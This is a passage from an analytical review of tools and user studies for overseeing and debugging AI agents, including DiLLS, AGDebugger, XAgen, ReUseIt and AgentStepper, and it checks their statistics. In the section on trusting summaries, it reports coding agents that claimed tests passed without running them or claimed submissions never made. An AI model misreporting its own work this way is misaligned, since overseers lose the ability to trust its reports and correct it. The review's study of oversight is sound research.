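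*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on whether they corrected them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at stopping the visible ones did not improve as much.

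Interviews and comments suggested that people needed both a way to intervene and the ability to recognise when a risky moment required their judgement. Planning can deal with some of these moments in advance. Before the aquarium run, a user could have specified that the family lived in Washington. But nobody could have known then that the agent would fail to find the youth price, so people could discover that defect only during the run or in a check afterwards.

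## DiLLS: showing a multi-agent run in three layers of detail

A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents with different instructions and tools. Microsoft's Magentic-One has five agents: Orchestrator plans and assigns the work, WebSurfer browses the web, FileSurfer handles files, Coder writes programs, and Executor runs them. The trajectory of a run includes the messages the agents send each other, often hundreds of them, and steps that serve the same goal can be far apart.

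In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a viewer that reveals the details of a multi-agent run gradually. They first interviewed eight developers of multi-agent systems, who usually tried to get an overall picture of the run, then looked for failures, then worked out how each failure fitted into the rest. One developer had to infer by hand whether the agents had followed their plan, because the log didn't record this. Another pointed out that a failed step may not matter if a later step makes up for it.

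### How the layers work

The three layers come from activity theory, a framework for describing human behaviour. An activity has a broad purpose, such as holding a volunteer event. It consists of actions with their own goals, such as coordinating the volunteers, and each action consists of concrete operations, such as sending an email. In Magentic-One, the activity is answering the user's question, an action is one step of the Orchestrator's plan, and an operation is something an agent does to complete that step.

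| Layer | What DiLLS shows | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Each plan, why the agents replaced it, and whether each action was completed, failed or never started | Where the run got stuck |
| Action | The instructions and summarised results for each operation within an action | What the agents tried |
| Operation | The original log, with links to web pages | Whether the summaries are right |

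Much of the information in the top layer isn't in an ordinary log, so DiLLS uses structured prompts during the run to have the language model assess its progress, explain why a plan failed and describe how the plan should change. Much of what a reader sees first is therefore the system's assessment of its own work. Sheng and colleagues adapted the prompts from Magentic-One, which already collects some of this information. After the run, a language model also summarises the operations.

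One run in the study shows how a reader can move between the layers. Magentic-One had to find how many more dog questions than owner questions appeared in the first table of a 2001 article by Sallander. The task came from GAIA, a set of test questions for AI assistants, and Magentic-One got it wrong. One participant noticed that the agents had changed their plan but were no further along. The agents had again found the article's web address without getting the information they needed from it, yet DiLLS marked these operations as progress.

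She opened the details to find out why. The agents didn't seem to consider everything they had learned under the earlier plans when judging their progress. She suggested tracking progress across the whole run. The misleading progress mark helped her find this problem, but only because she had compared the two plans and doubted the mark.

### What the developers reported

Sheng and colleagues ran Magentic-One on 50 GAIA questions and chose four runs that ended in wrong answers. Twelve developers each diagnosed two of these runs, one with DiLLS and one with a baseline that showed the log in chronological order. They had 20 minutes per run to find failures while thinking aloud, and then proposed fixes. Three developers reviewed each run with each tool.

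| | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Mean confidence (out of 5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failures named by all three reviewers | 20% | 58% |
| Failures named by only one reviewer | 50% | 17% |

The differences in reported failures and confidence were both statistically significant (p < 0.05). Participants also reported a lower workload with DiLLS.

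The researchers sorted the reported failures into four types. On the dog question, problematic planning would be making a plan that never included opening the article, and action skipping would be answering without doing a planned count of the questions. Incorrect operation assignment would be sending FileSurfer to search the web, and an operation completion failure would be WebSurfer opening the right page but failing to read the table.

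DiLLS had its clearest advantage in finding problematic planning and action skipping. To find either, a reader has to compare the plan with what happened later. One participant said this meant constantly scrolling back and forth in the chronological log. DiLLS puts the planned actions and their status in one table. Another participant said they had never realised that agents could skip a task.

### Were the reported failures real?

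The study can't show whether DiLLS raised the detection rate, because the researchers had no independent list of the defects in each run. They asked participants to support each reported failure with evidence, which probably discouraged careless reports, but they didn't check whether the failures were real. The averages work out to 44 reports with DiLLS and 27 with the log, and either total may include false alarms. In the StarCraft study by Khanna and colleagues, which had a list of known defects, fewer than a fifth of reports matched one.

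Counting failures also gives a higher score to a developer who reports several failed operations caused by one bad plan than to one who identifies the plan as the cause. A better test would be to apply the proposed fix and see whether the agents then answered correctly. Sheng and colleagues left this test out because debugging would have taken too long.

All four runs had failed, and the participants' task was to explain why. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether DiLLS helps people notice that a plausible answer is wrong, or whether it makes them suspicious of sound runs. A fair test would use an unlabeled mix of successful and failed runs.

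The higher agreement between reviewers with DiLLS probably concerns broad types of failure, not individual ones. Agreement on individual failures would be stronger evidence that they were real, since people working separately are unlikely to invent the same one. The agreement percentages fit 12 combinations of run and failure type with DiLLS, seven of them named by all three reviewers, and ten with the log, two of them named by all three. These counts imply only 29 and 17 mentions, well below the 44 and 27 reports, perhaps because several of one person's reports fell under the same type. So three people could count as agreeing that a run had a planning problem while objecting to different parts of the plan.

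People who name more types agree more often by chance. If the reconstruction is right, three reviewers picking types at random at the same overall rates would all have agreed on about 24% of the named combinations with DiLLS and 6% with the log. Actual agreement was well above both figures, so it wasn't just chance, but the gap between DiLLS and the log is partly due to the larger number of reports with DiLLS.

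DiLLS also marks failed actions and operations, so three people may agree because they all saw the same mark. One experienced developer liked that the viewer pointed to the faulty steps because this made it easier to confirm hypotheses. This is useful if the marks are right, but wrong marks could also produce agreement and confidence. The researchers could have tested this by changing a few marks and checking whether anyone noticed.

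Practice may also have contributed. The researchers balanced the pairing of runs and viewers across participants, but they don't report whether they also balanced the order in which participants used the viewers.

### Does hiding the detail at first help?

If DiLLS helps people find defects, the cause might be something other than gradual disclosure, because it also added summaries, status marks, progress assessments, filters and links between related operations that the baseline lacked. To isolate the effect of gradual disclosure, researchers would have to give two groups the same summaries, marks and logs, but show one group everything from the start and hide the detail behind clicks for the other. No published study of an agent viewer seems to have done this.

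The closest test, Springer and Whittaker's *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), is older and used a much simpler system, a program that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was. In the second experiment, all 12 students saw a gauge with the overall rating. Six also saw each word coloured by its emotional score as they typed, while the other six could click a button afterwards to reveal the colours. The paper reports only interview themes from this experiment, so we don't know which group understood the program better or noticed more of its mistakes.

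In their first experiment, 74 people used the program with and without coloured words. Beforehand, they expected the coloured version to be more accurate, but afterwards they were evenly split on which they preferred. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge alone thought it took the context of their writing into account. In fact, both versions scored individual words in the same way, but the colours showed odd scores that the gauge's overview hid.

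Springer and Whittaker suggest starting with simple feedback that may hide errors, so that people can form a rough idea of how the system works. That may suit a mood gauge, but a viewer for finding defects shouldn't hide errors.

Among studies of agent viewers, the *Atlas* study comes closer to separating the effect of the display from the effect of the information. Both of its interfaces gave access to the full transcript, including the directions the agent had considered and dropped. Participants often missed these in the transcript, but *Atlas* showed them as branches of a tree, with the agent's reasons. Eight of the 14 participants treated these branches as ideas they could return to. Suh and colleagues conclude that the interfaces differed in how easily people could read the information, not in whether it was available. However, *Atlas* also added several ways to arrange the agent's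 outputs, and the study measured people's ratings, not whether they found defects. Some participants found the two interfaces equally useful for judging whether findings contradicted each other.

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used agent runs with known errors. Their baseline was a chat window with the agent's output and a checklist of its main steps, roughly an overview with little detail. Their viewer, Trace2Flow, added a graph in which people could click any step to see its inputs, settings and outputs. In one run, the agent added every customer review to a spreadsheet when it should have added only the new ones.

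Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct judgement were about 14 times higher with the graph, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 100.

Every run that participants reviewed contained an error, so someone who rejected them all would have got a perfect score. But participants also answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly with the graph, compared with 57% without it. Greater suspicion can't easily explain that difference, so the graph probably did help them understand the runs. This supports giving people access to the detail, but it doesn't show that the detail should start out hidden. Participants mostly succeeded when they compared several sources of evidence. A layered viewer can make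 this comparison easier or harder, depending on how many clicks separate the sources.

The evidence from AgentGUI, which displays a run at several levels of detail, has the same limitation. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about how long things took and which files the agent produced. It has a timeline and a file view for these questions, so the layering may have contributed little to the savings.

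For *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) consulted five developers over six months about comparing repeated runs of the same task. The developers wanted layers of detail, starting with an overview, and insisted on access to the original logs. The researchers evaluated the viewer through a case study and expert interviews, so its effect on defect detection is unknown.

There is also a theoretical argument for layers. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants became disoriented in long step-by-step logs. The paper suggests that people could find an error faster by checking large chunks of a run first and then narrowing the search. If each check halves the number of steps left, a run of 128 steps needs only seven checks:

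$$\log_2 128 = 7$$

The paper didn't test this idea, and it depends on people judging each chunk correctly. If each judgement is independent and has a 90% chance of being right, people will make seven correct judgements in a row, and so reach the faulty step, only about 48% of the time ($0.9^7$). A silent defect is harder to find this way, because the chunk that contains it may look fine.

### How far to trust the summaries

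People who use the summaries to decide which parts of a run to open can miss a defect if a summary is wrong or incomplete. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their language model could make mistakes in these summaries, but they didn't measure how often. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts checked an automatically built graph of scientific agents' work and found that 98% of its nodes and 96% of its links were correct. This is encouraging, but a correct summary can still leave out the decisive detail, as "loaded the orders file" would in the invented orders run. The one-sentence event summaries in *AgentStepper* could also leave out such details.

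Agents' reports of their own work can be inaccurate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who found that coding agents' final reports refer to about one in eleven of their actions, also checked 99 claims from these reports by hand and found support in the log for only 36. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. In another, it claimed to have submitted a code change for review, but the log showed no submission. The researchers deliberately sampled claims that a language model had judged in different ways, so these figures don't show how often agents' claims are unsupported in general.

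The language model's own judgements are more worrying for a viewer like DiLLS. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that lacked support but rejected only seven of the 36 that had it, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from its verdicts. DiLLS also relies on a language model to judge whether work has succeeded, and nine of the 12 participants in its study used the status of actions to decide where to look. The error rates may not carry over to DiLLS, because its model and task are different. But if DiLLS also marks work as successful too readily, readers will tend to skip the steps where something went wrong.

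A report may also describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. To measure this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of basic actions and compared them:

$$\text{Repair} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P) - \mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

$R$, $P$ and $L$ are the actions in the report, plan and log, and $|R|$ is the number of actions in the report. $\mathrm{LCS}$ is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, even if other actions come in between. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, then reads it again, but reports that it did everything in the plan. The report shares three actions with the plan and two with the log, so the score is 1/3. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

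Across 2,327 sessions, this score rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). The researchers conclude that when agents abandon a plan, their reports drift back towards it. But the formula itself produces part of this correlation. If the log contains every planned action in the right order, anything the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, so the score can't be above zero. The more the agent departs from the plan, the higher the score can go. The researchers controlled for sequence length, but that doesn't remove this effect. The individual examples are clearer evidence that a report can describe planned work as finished.

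A layered viewer should base its status marks on the log wherever possible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any reported outcome that has no action in the log to verify it. If an agent claimed that all tests passed but never ran them, the viewer would then show a warning instead of a green tick that only repeats the claim. Nobody in their study used such a viewer.

### Layered messages in ReUseIt

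*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) checks a web agent's actions against the page. The system runs a task several times and turns failures into checks for future runs. In one example, a user wanted a one-way flight but the agent selected a round trip. A check could require the page to show "one-way" before the agent continues. A language model compares a screenshot with this requirement, and if the check fails, the agent retries up to three times. If it still can't continue, the system shows the user a message with where and why the agent failed, what it did and how to help.

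This raised the agent's success rate on 15 tasks from 24.2% to 70.1%. The checks can still be wrong because a language model interprets the screenshots. When Liu and colleagues used a model to judge whether whole runs had succeeded, it matched a human's judgement in about 78% of 45 cases.

Nine people then used screen recordings, workflows and the agent's messages to work out why runs had succeeded or failed. Seven found the messages from ReUseIt helpful for understanding the agent's problems, and the other two were neutral. One participant wanted messages to begin with a short summary and give more detail on request. Another wanted them to state the problem, its cause and a possible solution. The paper recommends gradual disclosure based on the first suggestion, but only one person made it, and nobody tried a layered version of the messages.

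Accuracy mattered to participants too. One complained that, without ReUseIt's checks, the agent often said it had succeeded when it hadn't. Liu and colleagues warn that people's trust can collapse when an agent misreports its behaviour. A layered message with a false first line could be worse than a long one, because a reader who believes the task succeeded has little reason to open the other layers.

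Another participant said that knowing where the agent was likely to fail meant they didn't have to watch it so closely. Watching less closely saves effort when the checks cover the fault that occurs. But ReUseIt builds its checks from earlier failures, so a new kind of silent defect could pass every check.

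## AGDebugger and XAgen: editing and correcting a failed multi-agent run

A developer can test a guess about why a run failed by changing one thing and running the agents again, but with an ordinary log, that means restarting the whole task. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built multi-agent systems. The developers wanted to return to the last point where the agents were making progress and try something else from there. Two asked for breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen place. AgentStepper offers these for coding agents. After the interviews, the researchers built AGDebugger and tested it on Magentic-One, the five-agent system used in the DiLLS study.

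### Going back to an earlier message

Messages between Magentic-One's agents wait in a queue. AGDebugger saves every agent's state before the system processes each message. For WebSurfer, the saved state includes the open page's URL and scroll position.

AGDebugger lets the user reset the run to any earlier message and edit that message if they want to. It then loads the saved states, puts the message back in the queue and lets the agents continue. The user can see what the agents do on a second try, either with the same message or with that one message changed.

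Each reset starts a new branch and keeps the old one, much as some viewers for coding agents let people fork a run. The overview shows every branch as a column of rectangles, one per message, with a dash where the branch begins. It fades the messages a branch shares with the earlier run. If the task has a known answer, a tick or cross shows whether the branch's answer was correct.

One task in the study was to find how many at-bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks had in the 1977 regular season. The correct answer is 519, but Magentic-One's agents exchanged 71 messages and got it wrong. Participants noticed that WebSurfer had reached the right page but misread the table of statistics. Orchestrator's instructions were too general and left out steps such as sorting the table. The agents also often fell back on the figures for a famous player from that team.

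Orchestrator had asked WebSurfer to find the player with the most walks and report his at-bats. One participant changed this to an instruction to sort the batting table by walks, highest first, and report the at-bats in the top row. The edit tests whether the vague instruction caused the failure. If WebSurfer now answers 519, the clearer instruction was enough, at least on this attempt. If it fails again, the old instruction may not have been the problem, or WebSurfer may be unable to read the table with any instruction.

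### Finding errors and steering the agents

In the first part of the study, six people with computer science backgrounds each reviewed two failed runs. They used AGDebugger for one and a version without resets or the overview for the other. For each run, they knew the correct answer and the agents' wrong one, and had 15 minutes to describe the errors and propose fixes.

The researchers found the error descriptions equally good with both versions, though they don't explain how they judged quality. Five of the six participants preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit messages and reset. The study had too few people, and no independent list of defects, to show that the versions are equally good for finding faults. But it found no sign that resets help people find faults.

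That result makes sense, because a person has to suspect a message before editing it. Participants read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before trying an edit. The baseball log has 6,368 words, which would take about 25 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they must have skimmed it.

In the second part, eight new participants each worked on one of the two runs for 30 minutes while thinking aloud. They received the list of errors from the first part, so this part tested repair more than detection. Everyone edited at least one message, and they made 24 edits in total.

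| Kind of edit | Number | Example from the baseball task | Question it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| More specific instruction | 14 | Sort the table by walks and report the top row | Was the instruction too vague? |
| Simpler instruction | 5 | Find the player with the most walks, and leave the at-bats for later | Did it ask for too much at once? |
| Different plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with past baseball statistics | Would another method work? |

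The eight participants rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5 on average, although only two of them got the agents to the right answer. They may have valued what they learned from failed edits. Several said that trying variations helped them understand the agents, but the researchers didn't test whether their explanations of the agents became more accurate.

Both successful participants edited messages near the start of the run. One told the agents to sort a table before returning results, and the other told them to use code instead of searching the web. Using code produced a correct answer by avoiding the web page, so this gives little evidence of why WebSurfer had misread the table.

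Failed edits were also hard to interpret. Some participants told WebSurfer to visit three websites before replying, but it can carry out only one step per instruction. The plan may have worked with an agent that could follow it. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had any effect, and one used capital letters to try to stop WebSurfer from summarising the whole page. Nobody changed an agent's standing instructions or its model, and their comments suggested they were afraid of breaking something.

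### What an edit can show about a cause

If a message caused a failure, correcting it should make success more likely than simply trying again from the same point:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{success with the edit}) - P(\text{success after a plain reset})$$

A single attempt can't show whether an edit works better than a plain reset. If a plain reset works 20% of the time, someone who tries three useless edits has a 49% chance of getting at least one right answer ($1 - 0.8^3$), and could easily credit the last edit. A fair test would run the original and edited messages several times each from the same saved point. AGDebugger allows this, and Epperson and colleagues suggest repeating edits, but their study didn't compare edits with plain resets.

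The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. One coding agent in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. Results still varied at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in the model's word choice.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found the same problem in multi-agent systems, also at zero temperature. When they repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, 39 of the 54 failed at least once. They also restarted failed runs up to three times each, which produced a success for 8.8% of the Magentic-One runs. At that rate, 24 plain retries would give at least one success about half the time. Magentic-One consistently failed AGDebugger's two tasks, so lucky successes were probably less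 common there, but luck could account for one of the two successes.

Agents can also reach the correct answer while the fault remains. In one task used by Luan and colleagues, agents had to find how often New Year's Eve in Chicago had been snowy from 2014 to 2023, but they failed to extract the weather records. After a plain restart, they still didn't have the records, but they gave the accepted answer, 30%, and admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns.

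*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts AGDebugger so that a language model proposes a cause, edits a message or plan, and runs the edited version three times. A proposed cause counts as validated if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents mostly follow the edit but make little or no progress. If the agents don't follow the edit, the test is usually inconclusive. Of 63 tests on easier tasks, 22 validated the proposed cause, 8 partly validated it, 15 refuted it and 18 were inconclusive. On a harder set, 57 of 99 tests were inconclusive.

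In one inconclusive test, DoVer told WebSurfer to jump to the end of an article, but WebSurfer had no tool to do this. After the researchers added one and improved how WebSurfer handled PDFs, DoVer could solve three tasks on which its tests had been inconclusive. The AGDebugger participants who asked for three websites at once had also given an instruction that the agent could not carry out.

These rules are a clear improvement on a single rerun, but they can still mislead. If a plain reset succeeds 20% of the time, a useless edit would pass the two-out-of-three test about 10% of the time. The rule for refuting a cause can also miss a real defect when a run has several. In the baseball run, the vague instruction was a real defect, but improving it may change nothing if WebSurfer still misreads the table. Ma and colleagues make a related point that blaming a single step is difficult because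 agents often try several plans in one run, and each can fail for its own reason. When they reviewed 29 failed runs in which other researchers had labelled the responsible step, they found the label doubtful in 14.

Where an edit is made seems to matter a great deal. Luan and colleagues repaired 1.3% of failures by intervening at the last step, 3.7% at a random step and 20.1% at a step that an automatic checker flagged as suspicious. The checker also supplied advice suited to the problem, so its choice of step may explain only part of the gain.

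### When the agents don't return to the same state

A reset shows the effect of an edited message only if everything else stays the same. AGDebugger restores the agents only approximately to their earlier state, and it doesn't save the scripts running inside a web page or the data held by the website. If WebSurfer had sorted the baseball table by clicking on a column heading, reloading the page could undo the sort, and the next failure might come from the lost sort rather than the edit. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

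Even partially restoring a failed run helps reproduce the failure. Luan and colleagues found that the same failure recurred 68% of the time when they restarted runs from the beginning, and 81% of the time when they replayed the recorded steps up to the fault. The advantage was larger in runs with more steps to replay. Events after the fault could still differ, however. In one case, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but was refused in the replay.

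Newer systems restore more. The system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves the browser's memory, including running scripts, and can start several branches from one saved point, but it can't guarantee an identical state when outside services are involved. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that also rolls back changes to remote services but leaves the agent's memory of its failed attempts intact. Keeping that memory helps an agent recover from a mistake, but it would spoil a test of a suspected cause, because the agent would start the second attempt knowing more than it did at the start of the first.

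The wording of an edit may also affect the result, since a person may write something the agent never would. *Thought Branches* (Macar, 2025) compared artificial edits to a model's reasoning with passages that the model had generated itself and the researchers had selected for their content. On decision-making tasks, the artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with the selected passages. This may not hold for messages between agents, but an edit could fail because of how someone phrased the idea, even if the idea was right.

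### XAgen and its automatic judge

AGDebugger users have to find the suspicious message by reading. XAgen (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) is designed to shorten that search for people with less technical knowledge. The researchers interviewed 12 practitioners at one multinational company. Most were developers, and two were specialists in other fields with limited AI expertise. One participant sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix, and another complained that agents carry on "even though nothing went right."

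XAgen turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools that lights up as the run proceeds. Users can comment on a task's output or edit the agents' instructions, then rerun the workflow. A language model also scores each task's output, taking users' earlier comments into account. The score is 1 if the output meets the requirements, 0 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the model is unsure. A ring on the flowchart shows the average score over past runs, and clicking an icon shows the model's reasons.

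Eight employees tried XAgen and a baseline (raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial monitoring dashboard) in 20-minute sessions. They had to improve two workflows that the researchers had deliberately set up badly. One produced a web page without styling. The other wrote a literature review with a table that listed only authors, years and links.

Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart most and found the feedback feature least useful, partly because they had too little time for several rounds of changes. Wang and colleagues say XAgen helped people locate failures more easily, but they base this on participants' reports. They did not measure how many failures people found, how long it took or whether the corrections worked, though they plan to add such measures. The paper's examples of planted faults were visible in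 the output, so the study provides little evidence about silent defects.

The paper reports no case in which the judge misled someone, but the researchers didn't check its verdicts, so they could have missed such a case. Some participants copied the judge's reasons straight into the agents' instructions, and one found its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own." A mistaken reason copied this way could create a new defect in the workflow.

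The judge also has limited evidence because its prompt includes the task, the expected output, any earlier feedback and the final answer, but no tool results. In the invented orders run, the prompt would lack the row count that revealed the error.

Giving a judge the full record doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the step responsible for each failure. On long runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. The true accuracy is uncertain, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of just 28 runs, and the runs come from the collection in which Ma and colleagues found many doubtful labels. Three XAgen participants valued the judge for showing which agent was at fault, which is easier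 than finding the step. Someone using such a judge with AGDebugger would usually look at the right agent but could often edit the wrong message.

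## AgentStepper: a debugger tested on known bugs

The *AgentStepper* study of February 2026 scored people on finding faults whose causes the researchers already knew, which the AGDebugger and XAgen studies did not do. AgentStepper is a debugger for software agents, and both bugs in its study were in the agent program, the ordinary code that carries messages between the language model and its tools. A bug there can ruin a run even when the model's decisions are sensible.

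### How AgentStepper records a run

A developer connects an agent to AgentStepper by adding a few lines of code just before and after each model request and tool call. The researchers did this for three agents, changing 39 to 42 lines in each. AgentStepper then receives a copy of every prompt, response, tool call and tool result.

AgentStepper displays messages in two columns, one for those between the agent program and the model and one for those between the program and the tools. A language model summarizes each message in one sentence. It also receives the previous message, with instructions to mention only what has changed, because agents repeat much of the same text in every prompt. The user can open the full message and compare it with another.

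After each tool call, AgentStepper saves the agent's files as a commit, a snapshot in a version-control system such as git. A side panel lists the commits with short descriptions, and selecting one shows what the agent changed. Developers can't usually see these intermediate changes, because agents typically work on a private copy of the code and hand over only a finished patch, or nothing if the run fails.

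AgentStepper can also pause a live run at a breakpoint before or after any of these events. The developer can then step through the run one event at a time or, as in AGDebugger, edit a message before continuing.

Participants in the user study read finished runs, so they could not pause or edit a run in progress. The study tested the columns, summaries, full messages and commits together. It provides no evidence on breakpoints, stepping or live editing, the features that distinguish a debugger from other viewers.

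### Twelve people and three runs

The researchers divided six computer science students and six PhD candidates into two groups with similar backgrounds. One group used only AgentStepper. The other had the agents' console output and log files, which they all chose to read in VS Code, a code editor. Each session lasted an hour, including three minutes to get used to the tools.

In the first task, participants had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run by SWE-Agent, which was adding income tracking to a personal finance program. The agent wrote the new code but then got stuck repeating the same edit to an existing file. The questions ranged from the agent's goals to which Python packages it had installed. In each of the other two tasks, participants had 12 minutes to find the bug that had made an agent fail.

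| | Plain logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the 14 questions | 64% | 67% |
| Found the RepairAgent bug | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Found the ExecutionAgent bug | 1 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Mean frustration over all three tasks (out of 7) | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The three-point difference on the questions is less than half a question. The paper's abstract describes the two figures as means and its results section describes them as medians, but the gap is tiny either way. In both groups, people who knew more about agents generally scored higher.

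Yet AgentStepper users felt significantly more successful on this task than people reading logs, and reported significantly less effort. The gap in frustration is also large, but some of it may come from failing to find a bug rather than from the interface, since people with plain logs failed in 10 of their 12 attempts.

### A successful tool call that changed nothing

RepairAgent (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) tries to fix faulty Java programs. To try out a fix, the model gives a tool called `write_fix` a patch that lists the lines to add, delete or replace. The tool applies the patch and runs the project's tests. If the tests fail, it undoes the patch so that the next attempt starts from the original code.

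Participants reviewed a run in which RepairAgent was working on a Java library for CSV files. Because of a bug in RepairAgent's own code, its patches never reached the library's code, but the tool call still returned a success message.

Suppose the model correctly identifies a line that mishandles empty fields and sends a replacement. The tool should change the line and test the new version, but it leaves the line as it was, so any tests would run on the original code and fail again. The model would then treat its untested fix as wrong and look for another.

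A log of this run could easily look like an ordinary failed repair. RepairAgent correctly fixed only 164 of 835 bugs in its original evaluation, and it called `write_fix` an average of 17 times on the bugs it didn't fix. AgentStepper's one-sentence summaries might not help either, because an accurate summary of the tool's result would repeat the false success message.

People could compare that message with the commit view, which would have shown the replaced line if the tool had applied the patch. The view showed no code changes, so the fault had to lie somewhere between the model's decision and the files.

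Even when `write_fix` works, it restores the original code after a failed test, before the tool call ends. A commit made after the call would therefore show no change whether the tool had undone the patch or never applied it. To tell these cases apart, the researchers added an extra commit right after the step that writes the patch, before the tool could undo it. The history then includes every patch the tool applied, even those it later undid, so a missing patch never reached the code.

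One of the six people with plain logs also found the bug, so the log probably contained some clue.

### A container the agent couldn't reach

The other bug was in ExecutionAgent, which Bouzenia and Pradel (2024) presented in *You Name It, I Run It*. The agent is designed to build a software project and run its tests inside a container, an isolated environment on the same machine. In the study, it was trying to build Gson, a Java library from Google. The container was running, but the bug in the agent's program stopped it from connecting to the container.

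Commits are less useful for this bug, because a failed connection doesn't change any code. The two columns may have helped instead, since they separate what the tools return from what the program passes to the model. A tool's output can differ from what the model receives in ExecutionAgent, which has a language model summarise any tool result longer than about 200 tokens before adding it to the next prompt.

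Three of five AgentStepper users succeeded on this bug, compared with one of six other participants, the same scores as on the first bug. If the commits were the main reason AgentStepper users succeeded, the gap should have been larger for RepairAgent. With so few participants, though, there could be a real difference between the two bugs despite the identical scores.

### Checking the claim of significance

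The paper reports that AgentStepper users did significantly better on both bugs (Mann-Whitney U test, threshold p < 0.05). The published counts don't support this for either bug.

Four of the 11 people found the RepairAgent bug. If the interface made no difference, any four of the 11 would be equally likely to find it, which gives 330 possible combinations. In 60 of these, three of the four are AgentStepper users, as in the study. Fisher's exact test adds the outcomes that are no more likely than this one, which are all four being AgentStepper users (5 combinations) and none of them (15):

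$$p = \frac{60 + 5 + 15}{330} \approx 0.24$$

The Mann-Whitney test compares every AgentStepper user with every person who read logs, which makes 30 pairs. The AgentStepper user did better in 15 pairs, worse in two and equally well in 13. Counting each tie as half a win gives 21.5 wins, compared with 15 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 4.6, so p is about 0.16. The ExecutionAgent bug has the same counts and the same results.

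| Comparison | Fisher p | Mann-Whitney p |
|---|---|---|
| Either bug alone (3 of 5 against 1 of 6) | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Both bugs pooled (6 of 10 against 2 of 12) | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Pooling the bugs brings the Mann-Whitney p-value below 0.05, which may be where the claim comes from. But pooling counts each person twice, as if 22 people had taken part. Someone who is good at debugging is more likely to find both bugs, so one person's two attempts aren't independent.

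Comparing the number of bugs each person found would avoid this problem. The paper doesn't give individual scores, but it reports that the people who found one bug were not the same as those who found the other. If two different people with plain logs found one bug each, either one or two AgentStepper users must have found both. An exact test over all 462 ways of dividing the 11 people into groups of five and six gives p ≈ 0.045 if one user found both bugs and 0.12 if two did.

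The result is still encouraging, because a rise from 17% to 60% would be very useful to developers and the advantage appeared with two unrelated bugs. Participants had to name the actual bug, so they couldn't score higher just by feeling confident or reporting more problems. But if one fewer AgentStepper user had found each bug, their success rate would have been 40%.

### Who took part, and what they compared

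AgentStepper is meant for people who develop agents, but only three of the 12 participants had developed or analysed one, and four knew nothing about agents beforehand. RepairAgent's developer would know what `write_fix` was supposed to do and might spot the problem much sooner in either interface. On the other hand, participants knew that the cause was a bug in the agent program. A developer at work would first have to rule out a bad decision by the model, a more common reason for a failed repair.

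The researchers excluded one AgentStepper user from both bug tasks because they had experience with the two agents. This was sensible and probably lowered AgentStepper's score. Even if that person had been included and had found both bugs, four of six AgentStepper users would have found each bug, against one of six in the comparison group, and Fisher's p would still be 0.24.

The baseline makes the results harder to interpret because people reading logs in VS Code had no list of code changes. AgentStepper users therefore had both a better layout and more evidence. Giving the log readers the same code changes as plain text files would separate these two effects. If they then found the RepairAgent bug as often as AgentStepper users, the extra evidence would explain the advantage. If they still did worse, the layout would probably matter too.

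### Evidence that isn't in the log

For a defect like RepairAgent's, evidence from outside the log probably matters more than layout. Rearranging the log can make a false success message easier to find, but the message is still false. The graphs in *TraceView* would contain the same message because they use the logged thoughts, actions and results. The comprehension scores also suggest this, since people could answer those questions from the log and AgentStepper's layout improved their scores very little.

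*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) calls a tool's response a silent failure if it has a success status but doesn't answer the request. For tools that write data, it proposes checking that a later read returns what the tool wrote. RepairAgent's program could have read the patched line back before running the tests, and the mismatch would have exposed the bug without anyone having to notice an empty commit.

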